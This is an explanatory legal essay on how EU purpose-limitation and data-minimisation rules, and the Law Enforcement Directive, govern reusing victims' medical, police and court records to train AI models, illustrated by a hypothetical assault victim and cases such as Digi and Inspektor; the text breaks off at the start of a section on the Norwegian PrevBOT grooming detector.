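# Purpose limitation and victims' interests when sensitive records become AI training data

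## Which records are at issue, and what do purpose limitation and data minimisation mean?

Purpose limitation and data minimisation are rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not later use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. Under data minimisation, it may use only the personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. These rules matter a good deal when hospitals, police forces, courts, counsellors and archives turn their files into training data for AI models. Many of those files describe the worst thing that has ever happened to someone, who gave the details to get treatment, protection or a conviction.

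In an invented case, Ruth's partner breaks her wrist and grabs her by the throat. A doctor at the emergency department records the injuries and what Ruth says caused them, so that colleagues can treat her. The next day a police officer photographs the bruises before they fade. Ruth gives the police a statement that names her partner, her sister and the address she has moved to. Over the following months she sees a counsellor at a charity, who keeps notes to remember where the last session ended. The notes mention Ruth's nightmares, her drinking and her doubts about whether to go back. A criminal court later convicts the partner and publishes a judgment that recounts the evening in some detail, because courts have to give reasons.

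People who build AI systems have plausible uses for all five records. A hospital might want software that flags partner violence when patients say they fell down the stairs. A police force might want help sorting photographs, and a company might want a chatbot that talks sensibly to people in distress.

### How a record becomes training data

The hospital's software would be a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Underneath, it is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values by example. The work goes roughly like this:

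1. Selection: staff search the archive for notes about injuries and copy them, Ruth's included, to a separate store. They may delete her name as they go.
2. Labelling: a nurse or a contractor reads each note and marks it "partner violence" or "other cause". These marks are the right answers for the model to imitate.
3. Training: a program runs each note through the model, compares the model's guess with the label and nudges the values so that the next guess will be slightly less wrong. It repeats this a great many times.
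4. Testing: developers run the model on notes they held back and count the mistakes.
5. Deployment: the hospital runs the finished model on new patients.

Each step counts as processing, which is the activity data protection law regulates. Article 4 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) defines processing as any operation on personal data, automated or not, and its examples include retrieval, consultation, adaptation, use, disclosure and erasure. Selecting the note is retrieval, labelling it involves consulting and adding to it, and training and testing are both use, even if no human views the data. Deleting Ruth's name is processing too. Deployment involves processing the new patients' data, and whether it also involves Ruth's depends on memorisation, meaning how much of her note the trained model retains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together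 the national regulators, takes the same approach to scraped web pages in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft treats collection, storage, organisation and retrieval as processing wherever the pages contain personal data.

The steps may also need separate justifications. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, guidance from a European project, advises developers to treat training, validation (checks during development) and deployment as having distinct purposes. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, also argue that training, validation and application are legally distinct stages, and that each may involve a change of purpose. Neither text is legally binding, and Funta and Kohlenz write about sales data. But if they are right, a hospital with good grounds for using Ruth's note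 to test a model it has bought does not automatically have grounds for using the note to train a new one.

### Personal data, and who answers for them

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. A note that doesn't name Ruth is still her personal data if somebody could work out from the date, the hospital and an unusual injury that it concerns her. Her statement is also her partner's and her sister's personal data, which complicates any claim that the record is simply hers to give or withhold.

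The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, and it is responsible for that use. When a hospital hires a software firm to train a model on the hospital's instructions, the hospital is the controller and the firm is a processor. If the firm then uses the hospital's notes to improve its own products, it has chosen its own purpose and also becomes a controller.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. These data include information on physical and mental health, sex life, sexual orientation and ethnic origin. Ruth's emergency note and counselling notes are plainly special category data. Having been the victim of a crime is not one of the special categories. This seems an odd gap, though in practice an account of an assault will usually reveal something about the victim's health or sex life.

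Controllers often try to reduce the risk by removing identifiers. Pseudonymised data have lost their direct identifiers, but someone with additional information, typically a key held separately, can still link them to a person. Nobody can reasonably identify a person from anonymous data, so data protection law does not apply to them. The difference matters more to Ruth than to most patients because her partner knows the date, the injuries and what the two of them said, and could recognise her note without a key. A stranger might identify her by comparing the note with the published judgment.

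The line between personal and anonymous data is in dispute. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) explains that the same dataset can therefore be personal for the organisation that shares it and anonymous for the one that receives it. The European Commission tried to write its own reading of the judgment into the GDPR through a reform package, the Digital Omnibus. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes how that attempt added to the uncertainty. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data, but the European Parliament had yet to settle its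 position. The existing definition therefore still applies for now, and a controller who strips names from free-text accounts of violence would be rash to assume that the result is anonymous.

The GDPR does not apply to deceased persons (recitals 158 and 160). If Ruth had died that evening, the only data subjects in the hospital's note would have been the living people it mentions. Homicide victims are therefore not data subjects in records of the crime, which is an uncomfortable result.

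### The principles and where they came from

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in a manner incompatible with those purposes. Further processing means any use for a purpose other than the original one. The hospital may therefore use Ruth's note for more than her treatment if the new purpose passes the compatibility test in Article 6(4). Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible if safeguards are in place.

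Data minimisation still applies after that. A hospital with a lawful plan for a violence classifier has to ask whether it needs Ruth's address, the free text, or her note at all. Ireland's Data Protection Commission adds in its *Principles of Data Protection* that a controller should use personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. For scraped training data, the EDPB suggests considering synthetic data first (artificial records generated to resemble real ones), setting precise collection criteria, filtering out whole categories of data, and pseudonymising or anonymising what is left. A hospital could apply most of these measures to its archive without much trouble.

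Storage limitation means that a controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with longer periods allowed for archiving and research. A hospital may have good clinical reasons to keep Ruth's note for years, but those reasons don't cover the copy in a training set, which needs its own justification and end date. Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to show that it complies with all of this.

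The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) traces these ideas to 1968. That year the parliamentary assembly of the Council, a human rights body separate from the EU, asked whether existing law protected privacy well enough against modern technology. A study concluded that it did not. The member states' ministers adopted a resolution on private-sector data banks in 1973 and another on the public sector in 1974, and within five years seven countries, including France, Sweden and West Germany, had passed general data protection laws. In September 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980). The guidelines include a purpose specification principle and a separate data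 quality principle, under which an organisation should use only data that are relevant to its purpose.

The Council of Europe's Convention 108 opened for signature in January 1981. Its explanatory report rules out storing data for undefined purposes and asks that information be "correct, relevant and not excessive in relation to its purpose". The drafters thought that the risk to a person generally depends on the context in which data are used rather than on their content, though they considered a few categories, including health data, risky in themselves. Ruth's new address, for example, is routine information in a hospital's appointment system but would be dangerous if her partner obtained it.

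### Which law governs whom

The GDPR covers hospitals, charities and companies, but not police, prosecutors and criminal courts when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The EU passed a separate law for them on the same day as the GDPR, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. The GDPR applies directly, whereas a directive works through the statutes each country passes to carry it out.

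| Record | Who makes it | Original purpose | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency note | Hospital | Treating Ruth | GDPR |
| Photographs | Police | Preserving evidence | Law Enforcement Directive |
| Statement | Police | Investigating the assault | Law Enforcement Directive |
| Counselling notes | Charity | Supporting her recovery | GDPR |
| Judgment | Criminal court | Deciding the charge and giving reasons | Law Enforcement Directive |

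The two laws share most of their principles, but their wording differs in ways that could matter for training. The GDPR requires that data be limited to what is necessary, while the directive requires only that police data be "not excessive", a phrase from 1981. For data on health and sex life, however, the directive allows processing only where it is strictly necessary. Article 6 of the directive also requires controllers to distinguish, as far as possible, between the data of suspects, convicted persons, victims and others such as witnesses, which the GDPR does not. This may be difficult, and *The Law Enforcement Directive*, a paper on the directive's conceptual problems, counts the sorting of witnesses, suspects and victims among them.

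A record can move from one regime to the other. If the police hand Ruth's photographs to a company for a commercial product, Article 9 of the directive requires authorisation in law, and the GDPR then governs the new use. A company that copies the judgment from the court's website is subject to the GDPR from the start. The United Kingdom has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 contains the equivalent rules for police.

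### What victims have at stake

Data protection law treats Ruth as one data subject among several. Her interests as a victim are wider, and EU law addresses some of them in Directive 2012/29/EU, which sets minimum standards for victims of crime. Grzelak (2018), in *Protection of Personal Data of Crime Victims in European Union Law*, reads that directive together with the Law Enforcement Directive.

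Ruth has an interest in privacy, since she may not want strangers to know what happened. Safety from the offender is a separate interest, because she might not care whether a data scientist in another city reads her statement, but care very much that her partner never learns the address in it. Her dignity suffers if contractors scroll through pictures of her neck to label them, even if none of them ever learns who she is. She also has an interest in deciding who uses her account and for what. She will probably want to avoid renewed trauma, such as from a letter about the assault arriving three years later. She may well want police and doctors to get better at detecting and prosecuting this kind of violence, for other people's sake or because her partner has a new girlfriend.

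These interests can conflict. Giving Ruth control means asking her, which may bring back memories of that evening. The most useful photographs for training a classifier to recognise strangulation injuries may be the ones she least wants anyone to see. If every victim in an unusual situation withholds her records, the model will probably be worst at recognising people in that situation. Early deletion protects Ruth's privacy, but she may need the same photographs if her partner appeals. Victims will weigh these interests differently, so a controller who justifies training by citing "victims' interests" should specify which interests and which victims it means.

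### Why training strains the two principles

Data minimisation presupposes that someone can say how much data is enough. This is difficult with machine learning because more examples usually help. Scaling laws describe this pattern by relating a model's error to the amount of training data. Suppose, with an exponent invented for illustration, that the avoidable part of the hospital model's error is proportional to N^−0.3, where N is the number of notes. Doubling N then multiplies that error by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81, a cut of roughly a fifth. This cut requires 1,000 more patients' records if the developer starts with 1,000 notes, but 100,000 more if it starts with 100,000, when the error is already much smaller. Because the error keeps falling as notes are added, a developer can always say that the next batch was necessary for a better model.

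Developers still have ways to decide how much data is necessary. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, separates limits on which attributes a developer uses from limits on how many records. One method of limiting records is to stop collecting data once performance gains level off. For the hospital, limiting attributes could mean dropping addresses and relatives' names from every note, while limiting records could mean training on 20,000 notes instead of 200,000. Only the second would keep most patients' notes out of training entirely. However, the paper acknowledges that machine learning systems typically have no direct, measurable way to verify that data are adequate, relevant or necessary. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, finds that practitioners are unsure how even common privacy techniques relate to the legal principle.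 A hospital that must demonstrate compliance therefore has to decide for itself how much data is enough and justify that decision.

Purpose limitation raises a different problem because the controller must specify the purpose when it collects the data. The doctor who wrote Ruth's note could not have named a model that nobody had yet thought of building. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the statute, goes further and describes the purpose of machine learning as finding patterns that people did not anticipate. Developers can also use a finished model for new purposes. Software that flags partner violence for a nurse could, with little change, score the credibility of people who report it.

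Enthusiasts for big data have concluded from this that purpose limitation is outdated and that legislators should abolish it, though the EU's legislators kept it. They arguably had good reason to, at least for records like Ruth's, because the harder it is to predict later uses, the less she can protect herself by choosing what to tell her doctor. But the principle protects her only if controllers state purposes narrowly. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" or "model training" is specific enough to count as a purpose, because a data subject cannot foresee from those words what will happen to her data. Ruth could foresee much more from "training a classifier that alerts emergency staff to possible partner violence", and a regulator could compare that purpose with the doctor's reason for writing the note.

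## When does data protection law allow a record to be reused for training?

Before it trains a model on Ruth's emergency note, a hospital has to answer four questions under the GDPR:

1. Is training a different purpose from the one for which the doctor wrote the note?
2. If it is, are the two purposes compatible?
3. Does the hospital have a legal basis for the training under Article 6?
4. Does an exception in Article 9 cover it, given that the note is about Ruth's health?

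The hospital can skip the compatibility question if Ruth consents to the new purpose, if a suitable EU or national law authorises it, or if the training counts as scientific research, but it must still answer the other questions. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, governs Ruth's photographs and police statement while the police use them for police work.

### When a copy has a new purpose

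The Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) concerned internet and television subscriptions rather than sensitive records. In April 2018, after a server failure, Digi, a large Hungarian provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the problem but, by its own account, forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" told Digi that he had accessed its data on around 322,000 people, and sent it a line from the test database as proof. Digi repaired the flaw, offered him a reward and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority then fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000) because it had kept the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose.

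Digi argued that the copy had the same purpose as the original, which was to keep subscribers' data available until engineers had corrected the errors. The authority replied that testing and error correction were a separate purpose. The Court assessed the copy by Digi's purpose in making it, which was to run tests and correct errors. It also held that recording data in a new database is further processing whatever the reason, because it comes after collection. This is a wider use of the term than usual, but it changes little in practice because the Court added that compatibility matters only when the purposes differ.

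Creating a training set means copying records into a new database, so a hospital has to justify the copying before any training begins. It doesn't seem enough for the hospital to say that the purpose is still "emergency care", because the doctor wrote the note to treat Ruth, while the developers want a tool for other people.

Funta and Kohlenz argue, however, that a controller can change its technical methods without changing its purpose. If the hospital uses software to summarise Ruth's note for the next doctor who treats her, the purpose is still to treat her. Their example of a change of purpose is a shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels and later uses them to train a system that recommends products.

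### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for comparing the old purpose with the new one:

- any link between the two purposes;
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the data subjects;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they are special category data or concern criminal convictions and offences;
- the possible consequences for the data subjects;
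- the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The list is not exhaustive, and the factors have no fixed weights. In *Digi* the Court said that they reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and that they keep the new use within people's legitimate expectations. It thought that Digi's copying had such a link, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service that customers were paying for, but it left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

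Hospitals should be careful about relying on this. Digi was repairing the system that served the customers whose data it copied, so the closest medical equivalent would be a hospital copying Ruth's record to fix a fault in its records system. A violence classifier does much less for Ruth herself. The Court also noted that nothing in the file suggested that the copying as such had harmed subscribers, that safeguards were missing or that Digi's data were sensitive, whereas an account of strangulation is clearly sensitive.

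Digi lost on the storage question because the Court held that a company may not keep a test database for longer than the tests and corrections require, even by oversight. The principles in Article 5 apply cumulatively, so a compatible purpose does not justify keeping a copy indefinitely. A hospital that keeps its training set "in case we retrain" is in a better position than Digi only if it can show that it actually plans to retrain.

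In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds a list of purposes that the law treats as compatible. A controller whose new purpose is on the list does not have to weigh the five factors, so any dispute would be about the wording of the list rather than Ruth's expectations.

### A legal basis, and an exception for health data

Compatibility and lawfulness are separate requirements, although the GDPR does not distinguish them clearly. Recital 50, in its preamble, suggests that a controller with a compatible purpose needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the original collection. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, are stricter, at least for research, and would require the controller to check that the original basis suits the new use. It often will, for example where the basis was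 a task in the public interest. Consent is more of a problem, because consent to one specific use does not cover another.

Of the six legal bases in Article 6, the plausible ones for training are consent, a public-interest task and legitimate interests. A public hospital would probably choose the public task if national law defines its duties broadly enough. A company would usually choose legitimate interests, and would have to show that the processing is necessary for a legitimate aim and that the data subject's interests, rights and freedoms do not override that aim (the balancing test).

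None of this lifts the prohibition in Article 9. The exception that lets a doctor record Ruth's injuries covers providing health care and managing health services. A hospital can argue that building a tool for its own emergency department counts as managing the service, but the argument gets weaker the further from the department the tool is used. Where the exception does not apply, the hospital needs explicit consent or a law that permits the use, such as a national statute on health research. Member states may also add their own conditions for health data, so a project that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

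### Ruth's note, put to the test

Suppose the hospital wants a triage tool that uses a nurse's reception notes to suggest which patients may need a private room and an early conversation about violence at home. An insurer asks the hospital for the same notes to train a model that scores life insurance applicants.

| Factor | Hospital's triage tool | Insurer's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Fairly close: both serve emergency patients | Weak: one treats an injury, the other prices a policy |
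| Context | Same hospital, same duty of confidence | Ruth confided in a doctor, not an insurer |
| Nature of the data | Health data, plus an accusation against her partner | The same |
| Consequences | Small for Ruth if the copy stays secure | Higher premiums for people with histories like hers, perhaps for her too |
| Safeguards | Pseudonymisation, access for hospital staff only, a deletion date | The same measures would hide her name but would not stop the scoring |

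The triage tool would probably pass. The note's sensitivity counts against the tool, so the hospital would need serious safeguards and should tell patients about this use. It should also consider the consequences for Ruth when she comes back, because a warning on a screen that her partner can see would be dangerous for her. If the hospital deals with that, the legal basis should be manageable, and the outcome will depend on whether the health-care exception in Article 9, or a national law, covers software development.

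The insurer's plan fails almost every part of the compatibility test. Pseudonymisation helps very little, because the main harm comes from the finished model's effect on people who have disclosed violence, and the model can cause that harm without data that identifies Ruth. Patients who heard about the arrangement might also stop telling doctors how they got hurt. Even if the insurer could establish compatibility, it would struggle to find an Article 9 exception other than explicit consent.

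Neither result depends on the software, which could be nearly identical in both cases.

### When training counts as research

Article 5(1)(b) presumes that further processing for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller adopts the safeguards that Article 89 requires. This is very attractive to developers because, according to the EDPB, neither a hospital that shares notes for another organisation's research nor the recipient has to run the compatibility test. Both still need a legal basis and an Article 9 exception.

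Much therefore depends on the meaning of "scientific research", which the GDPR does not define. Recital 159 asks for a broad reading that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. A company training a model can fairly claim to be doing technological development. The EDPB accepts that research may be commercial but says the term must not be stretched beyond its common meaning. *Scientific research* (2026), an EDPB factsheet from June, limits the exemptions to activities that are "genuinely scientific".

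The draft guidelines list six indicators of the real thing:

- a methodical and systematic approach, normally with a hypothesis or, in exploratory work, a stated objective;
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field;
- verifiable results, open to criticism and shared with others;
- autonomy and independence, with qualified researchers who can choose their questions and publish their findings;
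- the aim of adding to society's general knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways.

A project that meets all six criteria is presumed to be research. If it misses some, the controller has to explain why it should still count as research.

The EDPB gives a clear example of work that counts as research and another of work that does not. In the first, an AI start-up and a university faculty study bias in generative models. A foundation funds the work, an independent ethics board reviews it, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In the second, a retailer's marketing staff analyse customers' purchases to improve the firm's marketing, and share the results with nobody. The insurer's risk score looks much like the retailer's analysis, but it uses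 more sensitive data.

Most commercial model development falls between these examples. A company may have excellent scientists, a careful method and a product that would help patients, but also a fixed commercial goal and no intention of letting outsiders check the work. The draft accepts trade secrets as a legitimate limit on sharing, so keeping some details secret doesn't by itself disqualify a project as research. A firm that publishes nothing and has no ethical review would find it harder to qualify. Routine product development probably isn't research under these criteria. A hospital and a company studying a violence classifier would probably qualify if they preregister the study, obtain ethics approval and publish the classifier's error rates.

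If the partners want to reuse the same notes to improve a product after the paper is published, the presumption no longer helps and they have to run the compatibility test. If the company instead sells the model it trained during the study, the draft's start-up example does not settle whether that is a legitimate commercial use of the results or a way of getting Ruth's note into a product by calling the work research. The answer depends partly on whether the model has memorised the note, an issue the EDPB addressed in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. A regulator would do well to ask at the start whether the partners would still run the study if nobody could sell the model.

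Under the exemption, a controller may keep data for future projects in a reasonably foreseeable area of research, but not for "research" in general. It should use anonymous data if that is sufficient and pseudonymised data if not, and may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. The exemption can also cover selecting and labelling records, if those steps have a clear research objective.

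One of the EDPB's examples involves records much like Ruth's. A public education agency holds diaries in which teachers and school nurses describe pupils' behaviour and wellbeing. Researchers need an approved plan, and also ethical approval if they want health data. They sign confidentiality agreements and work in a secure environment from which they can download only aggregated results. The EDPB counts this as research. An emergency department could copy most of this arrangement, but the triage model might have to stay in the secure environment if it had memorised any of the notes.

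The EDPB took comments on its draft guidelines until 25 June 2026. The guidelines do not cover the other EU and national laws that specifically regulate research or health data, as Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026) points out. A hospital therefore needs to read them alongside its national law and, in time, the European Health Data Space, the EU's framework for sharing medical records. The European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, but a Council draft removed it in early 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

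### Stating a purpose for a model with many uses

A triage tool has an obvious purpose, but a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, can both draft letters and discuss a patient's injuries, and its developer cannot list everything that customers will do with it. Yet the Court in *Digi* repeated that a controller must identify its purposes no later than when it collects the data, and state them clearly.

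PANELFIT advises stating a separate purpose for each stage of the work, following 2020 draft guidance on auditing AI from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). PANELFIT also reprints an ICO checklist under which controllers identify and document their purposes, include them in their privacy information, and review them regularly. To use data for a new purpose, controllers must check that it is compatible with the original one or get specific consent, unless the new purpose is a legal obligation or a function set out in law.

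For general-purpose models, the regular review may be the most useful item on that list. PANELFIT recommends that controllers settle the purpose at the start of training or deployment and reassess it if the system produces unexpected results. A developer could begin with "a language model that answers questions and summarises text" and reassess that purpose when it finds that customers are using the model to assess asylum claims or counsel rape victims. But the reassessment comes late for anyone whose records are already in the training set. A hospital asked to supply notes for such a model cannot really compare the new purpose with the original one, because the new purpose is mostly unknown. The cautious answer is to refuse until the developer can be more specific.

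### Sensitive data for correcting bias

The EU's AI Act also contains a narrow permission. Article 10(5) originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For example, if the hospital's triage tool overlooks violence against women from an ethnic minority, nobody can find the pattern without knowing which patients belong to that minority.

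In 2026 the EU widened the permission through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the half of the Commission's reform package that amends the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, as recorded in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the law took effect in late July. A new Article 4a extends the permission beyond providers of high-risk systems, as explained in COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It now covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission had also wanted to lower the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but Parliament and the member states kept the stricter one.

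This lets a developer use Ruth's ethnic origin to find out whether the tool works for women like her, and to correct it if it doesn't. It does not allow general training on the archive. Strict necessity should also rule out using real records if the developer could find the same bias with synthetic ones. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, apart from Article 4a and one other provision. Complying with the AI Act is therefore no defence to a complaint about purpose limitation.

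### The Digital Omnibus and the GDPR

The other half of the package would amend the GDPR itself, and as of December 2026 it is not law. The Commission's November 2025 proposal included an Article 88c, which would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to build and operate AI. It also included a new exception to Article 9 for special category data in AI development. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the exception was proposed because anyone who gathers text on a huge scale will pick up sensitive information unintentionally, so a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

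The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, changed their position on Article 88c repeatedly in 2026. In April, Agence Europe (2026) reported that they opposed it, going further than the EU's data protection authorities, which had supported the idea if it came with safeguards. By June the recognition of legitimate interests had moved into the recitals, which, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes, can influence interpretation but are not binding in the way an article is. The article then returned as Article 88bis in the Council's negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

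Cornelißen (2026) describes that position in detail in *Daten-Omnibus*. Controllers could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI without consent, but they would still have to pass the balancing test. People would keep their right to object. The exception for special category data would be narrow, covering only residual data that ended up in a training set incidentally, not data collected on purpose. A developer who found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

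Industry groups mainly want certainty. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in September while Article 88c was still missing, complained that a recital would leave regulators in different countries free to reach different conclusions. White reported that the Irish government, which led the Council negotiations, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation. The argument for certainty, at least, has some merit, because many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and a company that operates in 27 countries can reasonably want one answer about whether it may do so.

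The most vocal critic is Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), he warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. His organisation, noyb, called the agreed text "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026), a statement published after the October vote. It objects that the rule would cover people who were never customers of an AI company, and data they entered decades ago. It also argues that the largest American firms would gain most, because they hold the most data, and that the Commission skipped a fundamental rights assessment.

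noyb reads Article 88bis as making AI processing automatically lawful. This is probably an overstatement if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives, since a company could still lose that test. But noyb is on firmer ground when it says that the Council's safeguards add little, because the duties they refer to apply to any processing already. ZTFR concluded that Article 88c would clarify the law without transforming it. If the same is true of its successor, industry would gain less from it than its lobbyists hope, and the public would lose less than Schrems fears. The risk is that regulators and courts treat the new article as a hint about how the balance should come out.

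Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and the institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. Germany was hardly defending privacy, since its main complaint, according to Cornelißen, was weak protection for trade secrets.

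Article 88bis would have a limited effect on a hospital archive because it deals with the legal basis, while the hospital's harder problems are compatibility and Article 9. The exception for incidental data would not help, because a hospital that selects emergency notes to train a violence classifier is deliberately collecting health data. The exception might help a company that scraped the web and happened to pick up the judgment in Ruth's case, though the company would have to delete the sensitive passages once it found them.

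A less prominent provision in the Council's text, a new Article 25a, could matter more to Ruth. Under it, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party who cannot identify the people behind them. If a developer bought 50,000 pseudonymised emergency notes, including Ruth's, and had no means of identifying her, it would owe her nothing under the GDPR unless it passed the notes to someone who could identify her. The hospital would still have to justify the sale.

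## May police and courts train models on criminal evidence?

The Law Enforcement Directive allows the police to train a model on Ruth's photographs and statement if a law authorises it and the training is necessary and proportionate. This applies only if training a model counts as police work. Norway's government and its data protection authority disagree about whether it does, and the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

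### Reuse within policing

Article 1(1) of the directive lists the purposes it covers: preventing, detecting, investigating and prosecuting crime, carrying out sentences, and protecting public security. Under Article 4(2), an authority that collected data for one of these purposes may use the data for another of them, or let another authority do so, if EU or national law authorises the controller to process such data for the new purpose and the processing is necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

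A police force must point to a law and show that it needs the data, but it does not have to pass a compatibility test as a hospital does. De Hert and Sajfert (2021) defend this arrangement in *The Fundamental Right to Personal Data Protection in Criminal Investigations and Proceedings*. They argue that the GDPR needs a general test because it applies to almost everyone, while the directive applies only to bodies with public powers and a short list of tasks. The only legal ground the directive gives these bodies is a task assigned to them by law. They cannot rely on a contract, their own legitimate interests or consent, so Ruth's agreement alone could not make a police project lawful. De Hert and Sajfert therefore reject Catherine Jasserand and Mireille Caruana's criticism that the directive lacks safeguards and departs from purpose limitation.

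Their defence works only if national laws are reasonably specific. Norway is not in the EU but has adopted the directive's rules. The aims of its main statute on police data, available in English as Lovdata's *Police Databases Act* (2010), include both effective policing and the protection of privacy. Section 4 of the original text, *Lov om behandling av opplysninger i politiet og påtalemyndigheten (politiregisterloven)*, lets the police use data for the purpose for which it was collected "or for other police purposes", with some exceptions. A clause that broad satisfies the first condition almost automatically. Any limit on reuse then has to come from the tests of necessity and proportionality, which the police are the first to apply.

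The test for using health data is strict necessity. In January 2023 the EU's highest court ruled against a Bulgarian law on the systematic collection of biometric and genetic data from people under investigation, Agence Europe reported. The case concerned collecting suspects' data rather than reusing victims' data, but a police force that planned to train a model on every assault file from the past 15 years would also be acting fairly systematically.

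Article 4(3) also permits scientific use, with safeguards, but only for the directive's purposes. Use for any other purpose needs separate legal authorisation under Article 9 and falls under the GDPR.

### The victim who became a defendant

The leading case on Article 4(2), the Court of Justice's *Inspektor v Inspektorata kam Visshia sadeben savet* (2022), began with an incident in a Bulgarian bar. In 2013 prosecutors in Petrich opened proceedings against an unknown person, in which a man identified as VS took part as a victim. Five years later the prosecutor formally accused everyone involved in the incident, including VS.

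VS also sued the prosecution service because the case had taken so long. In its defence, the service asked to produce files that the Petrich prosecutors had compiled on him in 2016, after complaints that never led to a prosecution. It wanted to show that the checks connected with those files, rather than the slow bar case, had caused the health problems for which he was claiming damages.

VS complained to the inspectorate that supervises data protection in Bulgaria's justice system. He argued that prosecutors had collected data while they regarded him as a victim and then unlawfully used it to prosecute him, and that they had no right to use the 2016 files in the civil case. The inspectorate rejected his complaint. He went to court, and the judges in Blagoevgrad asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the directive.

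The Court of Justice held that prosecution is a different purpose from investigation, even within a single case. The directive names the two separately. Investigators have to gather anything that might be relevant because nobody has yet established what happened, whereas prosecutors need data that prove the charge. Data necessary for the investigation may therefore be unnecessary for the prosecution, and the consequences for the person may be quite different. The Court concluded that authorities must treat each purpose in Article 1(1) as "specific and distinct" when they apply the two conditions.

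This was of limited help to VS, because his status as a victim did not affect whether the purpose had changed. Controllers must take account of a person's change from victim to suspect, but the Court treated this as part of their separate duty to distinguish between the two groups. Prosecutors could use VS's data against him if Bulgarian law authorised it and the use was necessary and proportionate, which the Court left to the judges in Blagoevgrad to decide. The GDPR applied to the civil case, because a prosecution service defending a claim for damages is not fighting crime. The prosecution service therefore had to comply with data minimisation and, subject to national restrictions, VS's right to object.

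Suppose the police took Ruth's statement to investigate an assault and now want to use it to train software that predicts assaults. After this judgment, they cannot treat investigation and prevention as a single purpose called "policing". They have to show that they need her statement for prevention, even if they needed it for the investigation.

The Court also accepted that authorities may use data beyond the offence for which they collected them. It cited recital 27 of the directive, which mentions developing "an understanding of criminal activities" and linking different offences. Training a classifier on a thousand assaults is arguably a way of understanding assaults. However, the recital seems to refer to analysts looking for patterns in crime, and building software for later use is at least one step further from the original case.

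### PrevBOT

The Norwegian Police University College wants to train a model to recognise grooming, in which an adult prepares a child for sexual abuse, often through online chat. It would train the model on chat logs from criminal cases in which the courts found that grooming had taken place. The tool, called PrevBOT, would patrol the open internet so that police could step in before any abuse happened.

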